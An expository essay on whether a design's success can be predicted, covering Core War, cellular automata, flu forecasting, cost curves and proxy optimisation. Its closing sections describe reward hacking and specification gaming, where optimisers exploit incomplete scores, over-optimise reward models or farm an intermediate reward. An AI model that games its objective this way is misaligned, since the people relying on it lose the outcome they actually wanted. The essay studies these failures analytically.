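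In a battle between N warriors, N points are spread evenly over the battle's duration, and the warriors still running at each moment share that moment's points equally. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 (0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second) and the loser scores 0.5. The scoring rule is short and explicit, but a warrior's score still depends on its opponents.

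Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, because each had specialised against the opponent it trained on.

They then ran the process in rounds, starting from 96 different human-written warriors. In each round, the program evolved a new warrior to defeat the earlier winners. Over the rounds, the new warriors did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before. Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against each opponent, although their code did not. This convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

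Some sets of three warriors beat one another in a cycle, like the three delivery vans. When each new warrior had to face the winners of up to ten earlier rounds instead of only the previous round's winner, the number of cycles fell by 77%.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict a warrior's success without running any battles. They used a standard text-analysis model to convert its source code into a list of numbers, then fitted a linear formula to those numbers. On warriors not used in the fitting, the formula accounted for up to 46% of the variation in how many of 317 human-written warriors a warrior could beat or tie with. Measuring this directly takes 317 simulations of 80,000 steps each, and a small change in the code can reverse the result of a battle.

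This formula is a crude adaptation function. It takes a design and estimates its success. However, it was fitted for a fixed set of opponents rather than derived from the rules of Core War, so it would have to be refitted if the human players rewrote their warriors in response.

### Why nobody can simply work out the winners

In Tierra, even a perfect formula for w in today's population would soon be out of date. w determines how many programs of each type are in the next generation, those numbers change w, and mutation adds new types. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible programs of 80 instructions, and a formula that covered them all would have to describe how each would interact with any mixture of the others.

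People often test a few designs from a large set and estimate how the rest will behave. This works badly when similar designs behave differently. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) changed the settings of one simulated flock of birds into those of another in small steps. The flocks in between resembled neither and looked disordered. Someone who knew only how the two original flocks behaved could have predicted little about the ones in between.

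Mathematicians have also proved that no general procedure can decide which patterns persist in worlds that can carry out any computation. The best-known such world is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The reason, as Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, is that asking whether a starting pattern will ever die out is equivalent to the halting problem.

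Ray points out that sets of instructions similar to Tierra's can also perform any computation. But the proof requires unlimited memory, and Tierra's memory usually has 60,000 cells, which can hold about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different arrangements. Because that number is finite, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to any run Ray could carry out. The theorem also doesn't rule out that most patterns people care about are easy to judge.

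The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a related idea that applies more directly to finite runs. He calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no real shortcut to its future, so that finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running it that long. Wolfram suggested that many natural systems are irreducible, and that this explains why people find complex systems so hard to understand. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that the definition is somewhat loose and that it is generally difficult to tell whether a particular system meets it.

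### Exact laws for a blurred picture

A shortcut may still exist for someone who wants less than the complete state. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for one in the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

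Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. The resulting pattern looks random, but three 1s in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven the step before, and those seven only from nine.

The row can be divided into blocks of three cells, where a block is "full" if it contains only 1s. A block is full after three steps exactly when that block and both its neighbours were full at the start. This is a complete law for full blocks, and it is identical to rule 128, another of the 256 rules. Under this law, every stretch of full blocks shrinks from its ends until it disappears. Anyone can use the law to predict when the last full block will vanish without tracking the individual cells, which appear random.

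Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules in this way. They failed with the other 16, including rule 30, and didn't know whether they lacked computing power or those rules had no such description. In their longer paper, they argue that large-scale rules tend to be simple, so the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

Even rule 110, a cellular automaton that can perform any computation, has a law. It never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can be present only at the start. The law is exact, but we learn very little from it, and it is still undecidable in general whether a given pattern will last.

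Israeli and Goldenfeld could choose any coarse description that obeyed a law. A designer has much less freedom, because they need to predict how many copies of one design will survive. A simple law for full blocks doesn't mean there is one for that number. Still, their result refutes the broader idea that a system with complicated details can't have predictable behaviour.

More lifelike simulations also have aggregate laws. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007), in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, simulated digital predators and prey whose complexity could keep growing. They found scaling, meaning the same mathematical relation holds across a wide range of sizes, and compared the mechanism to how large eddies in a turbulent fluid break into smaller ones.

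### A world where the function can be written down

Fletcher, Bedau and Zwick's *Effect of Environmental Structure on Evolutionary Adaptation* comes much closer to what a designer needs. Its agents live on a grid of 128 by 128 sites with different amounts of food. Each agent senses the food at its own site and the four adjacent ones, and can distinguish four levels at each, so it can detect 4⁵ = 1,024 conditions. Its genome specifies one of 128 moves for each condition. The model has no written fitness function. Agents lose food at a constant rate, die if they run out and reproduce when they have stored enough.

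After each move the agent eats, and the program then puts it at a random site. The food grows back immediately. An agent's average intake is therefore close to

p₁u₁(x₁) + p₂u₂(x₂) + … + p₁₀₂₄u₁₀₂₄(x₁₀₂₄),

where pⱼ is how often an agent meets condition j, xⱼ is its move in that condition and uⱼ(xⱼ) is the food it finds on average after that move. Anyone with a map of the food can calculate every p and u before the simulation starts. The number of possible genomes has more than 2,000 digits, but an engineer could find the best one by choosing the best move for each condition separately.

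Fletcher and colleagues studied how well whole populations adapt to different maps. They measured the expected utility of the best moves and the information content of the map, which reflects how many different conditions agents encounter. The ratio of utility to information predicted how much the population would grow, and information content alone predicted what fraction of the ideal food intake the agents would achieve.

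These laws exist because the agents hardly affect one another. They never use up the food, can't sense each other and interfere only when two of them try to occupy the same site. The formula would fail if a parasite were added, because the food an agent keeps would then depend on which other agents are present. A water pump on an isolated farm is fairly close to this world, but a telephone is much closer to Tierra because its usefulness depends on who else has one.

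### How rare the laws are

Nobody seems to have counted how many artificial worlds have laws of behaviour, so "generally" in Krähenbühl's argument is an impression. It is also based on an unusual sample, because artificial-life researchers look for worlds that surprise them. A world whose inhabitants followed an obvious formula would make an uninteresting paper, and few people would study it further.

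The researchers may also have found few laws partly because of their methods, since they would have found few this way even if many existed. In *Artificial Life as Theoretical Biology*, Miller (1995) complained that most work in the field was theoretical biology done badly. He warned that new sciences founded by computer scientists tend to lack explicit hypotheses, controlled comparisons and statistical analysis, and often fail to repeat and extend their own results. Researchers would spend months writing a simulation and only then decide what to measure. Taylor adds that the designers of Tierra and similar worlds had no theory of which features to include, so even interesting results were hard to explain in general terms.

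Miller wrote ten years before Krähenbühl, and some of the better experiments had appeared by 2005. Krähenbühl is probably right about worlds such as Tierra, where the inhabitants constantly change what counts as success. Nobody has produced a formula for w in such worlds that covers types yet to appear. But the evidence doesn't support the general claim that researchers find no laws of behaviour even when the underlying rules are simple and known, and it certainly doesn't show that looking for a law is totally illusory.

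### An optimiser needs only a score

Even if he were right about every artificial world, his conclusion about design wouldn't follow, because he assumes that only laws of behaviour would let a designer extract an adaptation function. An optimisation program needs only a number for each candidate, which can come from a black box. For example, engineers optimise motors with finite-element software without having a formula for the motor's losses.

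A simulated world can serve as the black box. The program would insert a candidate, run the world for a fixed time, count the candidate's copies, and repeat the run with different random numbers. The average count estimates the candidate's success over that period, even if the world is irreducible and nobody understands why the candidate did well. Whether the candidate would survive for ever is undecidable, but that doesn't matter because each run stops after a fixed time.

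The Core War experiment shows that this can work in a world full of hostile interactions. Kumar and colleagues had no law that predicted the winner of a battle, yet one of their evolved warriors defeated 80% of the human ones. In robotics, Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, similarly distinguish scores that measure the causes of behaviour from scores that measure its effects. To evolve a walking robot, one can reward a particular rhythm of the controller, but this requires knowing what rhythm makes a robot walk. Rewarding the distance the robot covers doesn't require that knowledge, although the robot may crawl instead of walking.

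Researchers can also score whole worlds. In the 2024 study that included the flocks, Kumar and colleagues examined all 262,144 automata of the same type as the Game of Life. They ran each one, turned its states into pictures, and used an AI model trained on images and text to compare each picture with the most similar earlier one. Worlds that kept producing unfamiliar pictures scored highly, and the Game of Life ranked in the top 5%. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model that proposes new targets as the search proceeds. Neither search required a theory of any of the worlds. But the scores measure how new a world looks, or how well it fits a target, by the standards of a model trained on human material. They don't measure what survives.

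Researchers can find laws of behaviour by scoring simulations. Kumar and colleagues scored simulations with different numbers of particles on how closely they resembled a caterpillar, and found that the caterpillar formed only when there were at least 1,000 particles.

Krähenbühl's argument can be repaired, but only with premises that have little to do with laws. One is that runs take time and their results vary. If one design survives in 50% of runs and another in 52%, each needs about 5,000 runs before the difference is twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. A search with 50 candidates in each of 100 generations would need 25 million runs at that precision. If a run takes a minute, that is about 48 years on one processor, or 17 days on a thousand.

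This takes a lot of computation but is possible, and a real search could need much less. Early candidates usually differ by more than two percentage points, and evolutionary methods can work with some noise. A rough predictor like the one for Core War could also be used to reject the worst candidates before simulating them. Because computers improve every year, this obstacle is shrinking and can't support a claim that holds for all time.

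The averages also leave out the spread of outcomes, which matters to a firm because it launches its product only once. A design that sells ten million copies in one run out of ten and none in the others has the same average as one that always sells a million. But a designer can calculate the spread from the same runs and include it in the score.

The most important premise is that the simulated world differs from the real one. A Core War champion competes in the simulator that produced it, but a motor designed in simulation has to work in the real world. Engineers understand the physics of robots well, yet Floreano and Urzelai describe the transfer from simulation to hardware as still under discussion. A market simulator would also need rules for buyers, rivals and regulators that nobody has written down, and it would leave out any use for the product that its programmers hadn't thought of.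 Whether existing simulated economies are accurate enough is an empirical question.

We can't use artificial life to measure that error. Ray wrote that he wanted to synthesise life, not simulate it. Tierra isn't a model of anything else, so there is no outside world in which one of its programs could fail.

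## How much can be estimated from data

Virologists predict which influenza strains will spread, and a year later they can check their forecasts against the strains that did. Success may be visible only afterwards, as Krähenbühl wrote, but these observations accumulate, and someone with enough of them can fit a function to past survivors and apply it to current candidates. An engineer may therefore be able to estimate part of the adaptation function even without being able to deduce any of it.

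### Forecasting which flu strains will spread

A/H3N2 is the fastest-evolving type of seasonal flu. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) reports that the virus gains three or four amino acid changes a year in haemagglutinin, a surface protein, which help it escape existing immunity. Manufacturers mostly grow the vaccine in eggs and need six to eight months to develop it. The World Health Organization therefore chooses the vaccine strain about 12 months before the season's peak, and has to predict which clades, or groups of closely related viruses, will be common by then.

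Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a fitness model for this purpose in 2014. Both also worked on Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues (2024), *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution*, which describes a later version. The growth rate of a clade is

F = −γ × (people's existing immunity to the clade) + (effects of its other mutations),

where γ is a number fitted to past data. Subtracting the average growth rate of all clades gives the relative fitness f. If f stays constant, a clade with share x₀ today has share x₀eᶠᵗ after time t. In practice f changes, because immunity builds up against whatever is circulating, so the modellers estimate immunity from infection records and antibody tests. They have written success as a function of the design and its environment, A(x, e), and they measure e.

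Errors in f compound over time. Suppose a clade causes 20% of infections, one other clade causes the rest, and the first clade's growth rate is higher by 0.1 a month. Its share will be 25% after three months and 45% after a year. A forecaster who thinks the advantage is 0.2 will predict 31% and 73%, which is too high by 6 percentage points at three months and 28 at twelve.

The original model did well. *The effects of a deleterious mutation load* reports that it correctly predicted growth for 93% of growing clades and decline for 76% of declining ones. Huddleston and Bedford tested a different model on viruses collected between 2005 and 2019, and measured how far its forecasts of each clade's share were from the truth. For clades that already had at least 10% of the population, with the usual delay of about three months before laboratories share their data, the errors in percentage points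 were:

| Months ahead | Average error | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 50 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 75 |
| 9 | 19 | 12 | 79 |
| 12 | 20 | 12 | 78 |

Half of the one-year forecasts were therefore within 12 points, but a few were almost as wrong as a forecast can be.

### Success without a measure of fitness

A forecast can also succeed for a reason that has little to do with fitness. Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, collected 120 cases in which a new H3N2 mutation had risen from nothing to about 30% of the population. On average the mutations then stayed at 30%, although one would expect most of them to keep rising, at least for a while. After two months, knowing that a mutation had been rising did not help predict where it would go next.

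The chance that a mutation would take over was roughly equal to its current share, as it would be if the outcome were a matter of luck. Most other properties the researchers tried added little or nothing, including a score for how densely a virus's family tree branches around it, which is high for fast-growing groups in mathematical models of evolution. Yet *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* had used this score to choose strains close to the next season's viruses, about as accurately as Łuksza and Lässig's model did.

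Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues explain this with a simpler predictor, the consensus sequence, which takes the most common amino acid at each position in the protein. Although it uses no information about fitness, it was as close to future viruses as the high-scoring strains were, or slightly closer. Those strains did well because they resembled the consensus. A car maker might similarly find that a formula for predicting next year's best-selling features works no better than copying the average car on sale.

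H3N2 is under strong selection, so luck can't be the whole explanation. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues suggest that a mutation may lose its advantage quickly because rival variants catch up, or may help the virus escape the immunity of only some people. The H1N1 strain that has circulated since 2009 was more predictable, perhaps because people's immunity to it varies less.

Two papers are more encouraging. *Sequence-structured fitness landscapes predict influenza evolution* (Rodríguez-Horta and Barton, 2026) estimates the effect of each mutation by pooling information across related viruses. Simulations based on these estimates predicted which mutations would take over or disappear better than a model of pure chance or one that extrapolates current growth. *Predicting the antigenic evolution of seasonal influenza viruses using phylogenetic convergence* (Turner, Pattinson and colleagues, 2026)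 looks for mutations that arose independently in several branches of the family tree. The mutations behind past major changes in H3N2 were nearly always among the few that this method would have picked out from earlier data. The method gives vaccine designers a shortlist of changes to prepare for, but it doesn't predict when the next one will happen.

A good forecast can still come too late, as one did in the 2025–26 flu season. In September 2025, *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for September 2025 to September 2026* (Huddleston, Chang et al., 2025) predicted that a fast-growing H3N2 group called J.2.4 would take over in Africa, Europe, North America and Oceania. By February, one of its branches, subclade K, made up 91.5% of American H3N2 samples, according to *Vaccine-Elicited Antibody Responses to Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K* (2026). But the WHO had chosen the strain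 for the northern hemisphere vaccine before subclade K spread, so the vaccine was based on an older group.

Tests on ferrets suggested that the vaccine would work poorly against the new branch of the flu virus. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* found that it still prevented 72–75% of flu-related hospital visits and admissions among children and 32–39% among adults, which is within the usual range. Forecasters had correctly predicted which viruses would spread, but the ferret tests were a poor guide to how much protection people would lose.

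### Forecasting the cost of a technology

Technology costs can be forecast much further ahead than flu. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied a generalised form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology changes by a roughly constant percentage each year. With pₜ for the cost in year t, their basic model is

log pₜ = log pₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. Each shock permanently shifts the path, so a year of unusually expensive silicon raises the forecast for every later year. To forecast τ years ahead, one adds τ times the average past change to the latest value of log p.

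Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. At that rate, they would cost about $0.14 per watt in 2030 (0.82 × 0.9¹⁷). Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. If errors in the logarithm of the price follow a bell curve, that 5% implies about a two-thirds chance of a price between 5 and 41 cents per watt. That range is too wide for a solar firm to set a price, but narrow enough to show that a business plan based on 80-cent panels is probably wrong.

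The range widens for two reasons. If yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates μ from m years of data, the standard deviation of the error is

K√(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from getting the trend slightly wrong. With 20 years of data, the typical error is about two and a half times as large for a forecast 20 years ahead as for one five years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger.

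They tested the method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from the data available at past dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, the errors for all the technologies followed the same distribution. A forecaster with only 15 or 20 yearly prices for one product can therefore use the other technologies to estimate how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Experts rarely offer a comparable estimate of their own error, and their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

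Some costs have no trend to extrapolate. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, and Farmer and Lafond report much the same for oil and gas. Their method would not have predicted an oil shock for the architects in Lyon, but it would have given them a range of prices instead of a single price.

### What causes the fall

An older rule, Wright's law, relates cost to experience instead of time. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

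p = p₀ (Q/Q₀)⁻ᵇ,

where Q is cumulative production and b sets the speed of the fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used probabilistic methods of this general kind, backtested on more than 50 technologies, to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. Each forecast depends on how much of the technology people install. They concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels. The backtests support the method, but only later prices can test these particular forecasts.

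Wright's law describes how a product changes its own environment, so a fitted value of b is a partial estimate of the response map R, and the kind of number that the charging company lacked. But past data often can't show whether the law is true. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 10% fall in price each year (Moore's law) and a 27% fall per doubling (Wright's law) produce the same curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. A buyer who only wants next year's price can use either, but a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know which is right, because under Wright's law its purchases make panels cheaper, and under Moore's law they would have become cheaper anyway.

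### Why the curve doesn't pick the winner

Neither law predicts which solar panel will survive. Suppose one maker's panels cost 80 cents per watt and another's cost 84. If both get 10% cheaper every year, the first remains about 5% cheaper, so the curve doesn't help compare them. The second maker might overtake the first with a better process, but the curve averages over such differences.

The average price can fall because products fail. If two makers sell equal quantities of panels at $1.00 and $0.80, the average price is $0.90. If the more expensive maker goes bankrupt and the other takes over its customers, the average drops by 11%, although neither maker's panels have become cheaper. Part of the decline in a smooth industry curve may therefore come from the same failures that an individual firm wanted to predict.

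An engineer designing an electric pump for sale in five years can still use the curve to estimate what the solar panel that powers the pump will cost. That estimate supplies part of e, but the engineer also has to work out whether farmers will prefer the pump to a rival's.

### Markets full of random traders

An economy's total performance can be predictable even if nobody understands the people in it. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and a sale takes place when a bid meets an offer. The only restriction was a budget rule, which stopped buyers from paying more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their costs. That was enough for the programs to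 achieve close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

A market with four traders shows how this can happen. One buyer values an item at 10 and another at 6, and one seller has a cost of 2 and another a cost of 7. The largest possible gain is 8, when the first buyer trades with the first seller. The remaining pair can't trade, since 6 is less than 7. If the second buyer trades with the first seller instead, that trade creates a gain of 4, and the first buyer and second seller can still create a gain of 3, for a total of 7. So random behaviour achieves at least 87.5% of the possible gain here, as long as trading continues until no permitted trade is left.

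In the same example, whether the expensive seller sells anything depends entirely on who trades first, so an observer who can predict the total within 12% still cannot predict whether that seller will stay in business.

*Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the result and found that it also depended crucially on a subtle assumption about the trading protocol that nobody had noticed. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, compared a similar model with laboratory experiments on human traders, in which price limits had an effect although standard theory predicted none. The model's random traders accounted for many of the departures from the theory, but not all.

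### Societies of language models

A designer can't use random traders to find out whether people would like a new telephone. Researchers now build simulations in which language models play the people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) cites simulations of social networks, economies and world wars. These agents can respond to a product that nobody has sold before, because a programmer can describe it to them. If their responses were realistic, this would remove one of the main limits on fitted functions.

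The evidence for this is thin. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a review, describes methods for validating such simulations as being at an early stage. In some early tests, human judges assessed whether the agents seemed believable, which doesn't establish whether they behave as people do. The review also reports that results change with the wording of the instructions and the version of the model. Most studies that measured the variety of the agents' behaviour, it adds, found less than among humans, with the agents tending towards an average person.

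Products often depend on customers who are far from average. Suppose the most that customers would pay for a gadget averages $50, with a standard deviation of $20, and the firm charges $80. If these maximum prices follow a bell curve, about 7% of customers will buy it. A simulation with the correct average but half the spread would predict about 0.1%, so the firm would abandon a product that might have made money.

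*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for testing whether simulation results are robust. An obvious test is to reword the instructions and see whether the result holds. A proposal described in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* goes further. The simulation must first reproduce established experimental findings, and researchers then use it to predict new ones. The second stage is more convincing, because the established findings may have been in the language model's training data, and the simulation could simply be reproducing them from there.

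### Where fitted functions run out

The flu models work with variants of a known type. Each new strain has versions of the same proteins, built from the same 20 amino acids, and laboratories already record its sequence. The cost forecasts use a single quantity that people have recorded for decades. By contrast, no amount of data on the telephones of 1990 would have yielded a coefficient for cameras, because none of those telephones had a camera.

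How far ahead a forecast can reach depends on how quickly such new things arrive. Meijers and colleagues define a prediction horizon, beyond which a forecast adds little information, and put it at about a year for models of this type, a limit set by new variants. Solar costs can be forecast further ahead because the forecaster doesn't need to know which invention will make panels cheaper, only that inventions have kept doing so at a fairly steady rate. Adding up many designs hides how each one fares, which makes the total easier to predict but less useful to someone who has to choose one of them.

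So Krähenbühl is wrong if he means that nothing about success can be calculated before a launch. His claim is more defensible for radically new products and for the distant future of any particular product. Many design decisions are less predictable than the spread of a new strain of flu but more predictable than the success of the first mobile telephone, and a firm can use its own records to check how far to trust a fitted formula.

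### A test on past designs

A pump maker could test a formula by hiding the outcomes of some past launches and trying to predict them. It would choose a date, say January 2018, and fit the formula using only what it knew then. It would apply the formula to every pump launched in the following year, including rivals' pumps and those that soon disappeared, and check which were still selling one, three and five years later. It would then repeat the test for other starting dates.

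Later information can easily leak into such a test. Huddleston and Bedford note that even the definition of a clade can contain it, since biologists may have drawn the clade's boundaries after seeing which viruses did well. "Compact solar pumps" could be a similar category if the industry adopted the name only after those pumps had succeeded. *VirPLM*, a model for choosing flu vaccine strains, shows how to prevent this. Its developers set cut-off dates in the months when the WHO usually meets, restricted both the model and the list of candidate strains to data from before each date, and used later viruses only for scoring. A firm that uses a language model in its formula must also test it on launches that took place after the model's training ended.

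The formula also needs a simple baseline for comparison. For flu, the baseline was the consensus sequence or a mutation's current share. For pumps, it might be the rule that a new model will do as well as its maker's previous one. If the formula predicts no better than that rule, the variables the firm's engineers favour don't improve the prediction, even if the formula is right 80% of the time.

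The results should be broken down by time since launch and by distance from earlier designs. Distance can be measured by counting the features that fall outside the range of anything sold before the cut-off date. Accuracy will probably decline as either increases, and the formula is no longer useful once it stops beating the simple rule. No formula will reach 100% accuracy, because early chance events can decide the outcome, as they did for the songs in the download experiment.

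Most firms will have too few cases. Meijers and colleagues have about 40,000 new flu sequences a year, while a pump maker may find only 40 comparable launches at a given distance. If the formula is right about 28 of them, its accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of 7 points, which is too imprecise to show that it beats a rule that is right 60% of the time. The firm could pool its records with those for compressors and generators, as Farmer and Lafond pooled 53 technologies, but it would have to assume that all these machines succeed for similar reasons.

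The records also leave out the designs that firms rejected, so the formula may be badly wrong about them. An optimiser makes this worse because it searches all possible pumps for the highest score and may well find it among designs unlike any in the data.

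## Optimising a substitute objective

Without the adaptation function, an engineer has to optimise something else, such as a fitted formula or a simple measure like energy loss. Krähenbühl regards any such cost function as a practical simplification that covers only a tiny part of a design's interactions with its environment. He points out that an engineer who uses one makes two assumptions, usually without stating them:

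- the parameters they have chosen to vary allow the improvements that matter;
- the cost function varies in much the same way as the adaptation function, so that both have their best point in roughly the same place.

He warns that both assumptions become harder to maintain as the design approaches the ideal. An engineer who varies only the air gap and the winding of a motor soon gets most of the improvement those two parameters allow. Any further large improvement has to come from a change such as a different type of motor. Adding parameters would help, but it would also let the search change more things that the cost function leaves out.

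Krähenbühl complains that academic researchers, including his own group, work mostly on search methods and neglect the cost function. He thinks the results depend a little on the method but fundamentally on the cost function.

### The last fifth of the score

Suppose an engineer must choose the speed x of a pump. The score is J = 10x − x², the value of the water delivered minus the cost of electricity. This score leaves out wear, which costs 0.2x³, so the true value is V = 10x − x² − 0.2x³.

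| Speed x | Score J | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 14.4 |
| 2.74 | 19.9 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 21 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 |

The pump is worth most at a speed of x = 2.74, where J is about 80% of its maximum. Increasing the speed to x = 5 raises J to its maximum of 25 but reduces the pump's value to zero.

At low speeds J rises steeply and wear hardly matters, so running the pump faster raises both the score and the true value. J is almost flat near its maximum, so even a modest omitted cost can outweigh the remaining gain. Raising the speed from 4 to 5 adds only 1 to the score but 12.2 to the cost of wear.

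If wear cost a hundredth as much, the best speed would be 4.93, and an engineer who chose 5 would lose less than 0.01. The assumption that both functions peak in roughly the same place would then be sound. But the engineer cannot distinguish the two cases by examining J alone.

### The best of a hundred pumps

Even a score that leaves nothing out contains errors. Suppose an engineer tests 100 pumps whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, the pump with the highest score will score about 3.5 but have a true value of only about 1.8. Picking the highest score favours pumps with large positive errors as well as good pumps, and in this case error accounts for half of the winning score on average.

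Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value has been overestimated, even when no individual estimate is biased. If three options are equally good and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options.

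The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because errors then determine the choice less often. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the disappointment averages 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The original paper reported only 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

They recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected before the test. For the hundred pumps, this means halving every score, which removes the bias from the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some measurements are more reliable than others. A pump that scores 3 in the usual test is worth an estimated 1.5. One that scores 2.5 in a test whose error has half the standard deviation is worth an estimated 2, so the engineer should prefer it.

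To make this correction, an engineer has to know roughly how large the errors are. For designs unlike anything tested before, nobody may know.

### Four kinds of failure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

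- **Regressional:** the measure differs from the goal by some error, as with the hundred pumps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and considers this variant the easiest to deal with because a Bayesian correction works.
- **Extremal:** the measure follows the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes, as with the pump's speed. This is harder to anticipate, because the relation may change sharply.
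- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together without one causing the other. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both long and good. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better.
- **Adversarial:** somebody who knows the measure manipulates it. A supplier might tune a pump to do well under the exact conditions of the buyer's test.

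The remedy depends on the variant. More careful measurement would reduce the optimiser's curse, but it wouldn't help the engineer who ignored wear, because J could be measured without error and still have its maximum at a worthless design.

### What happens to anything the score omits

Wear was a single omitted cost, and it had a convenient formula. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when omitting something from the objective must eventually do harm, whatever search method the machine uses. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives the machine a score that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but they all compete for limited resources.

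Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value the total of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the score keeps rising until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, so the site is worse than it was before optimisation.

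The loss stops there only because I have assumed that diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete score will eventually push the true value below any chosen level if two conditions hold:

- going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable;
- an omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

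Stated mathematically, the first condition is that the set of feasible states above any given level of value is compact. It tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute adds less value, or takes more resources, than the one before.

The model's assumption that all attributes compete for the same resources is important. If the score ignores durability, an optimiser will choose cheaper bearings for a pump, because the money saved can be spent on something the score counts. Leaving the colour of the casing alone costs almost nothing, so the optimiser would gain little by changing it. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, called the results interesting but raised a concern about how far they apply to real settings.

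Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to require the machine to leave every omitted attribute as it was, so that any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. But the designers then have to protect things they have not listed. The second is for people to revise the score as conditions change. This works in the model if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react.

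Scores can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for an intermediate step can lead a system to pursue that step instead of the real goal. Suppose a delivery robot earns 20 points for each parcel, and a delivery takes 100 steps. To encourage deliveries, the designer adds 1 point for every step the robot spends at a customer's door. The robot can now earn almost five times as much by standing at one door for ever as by delivering parcels.

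### Rare large errors

With errors like those in the test of 100 pumps, it always helps to test more candidates. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. But suppose that one pump in 1,000 triggers a fault in the measuring equipment, which adds 100 to its score and has nothing to do with its quality. The average true value of the winning pump is then:

| Pumps tested | Without the fault | With the fault |
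|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
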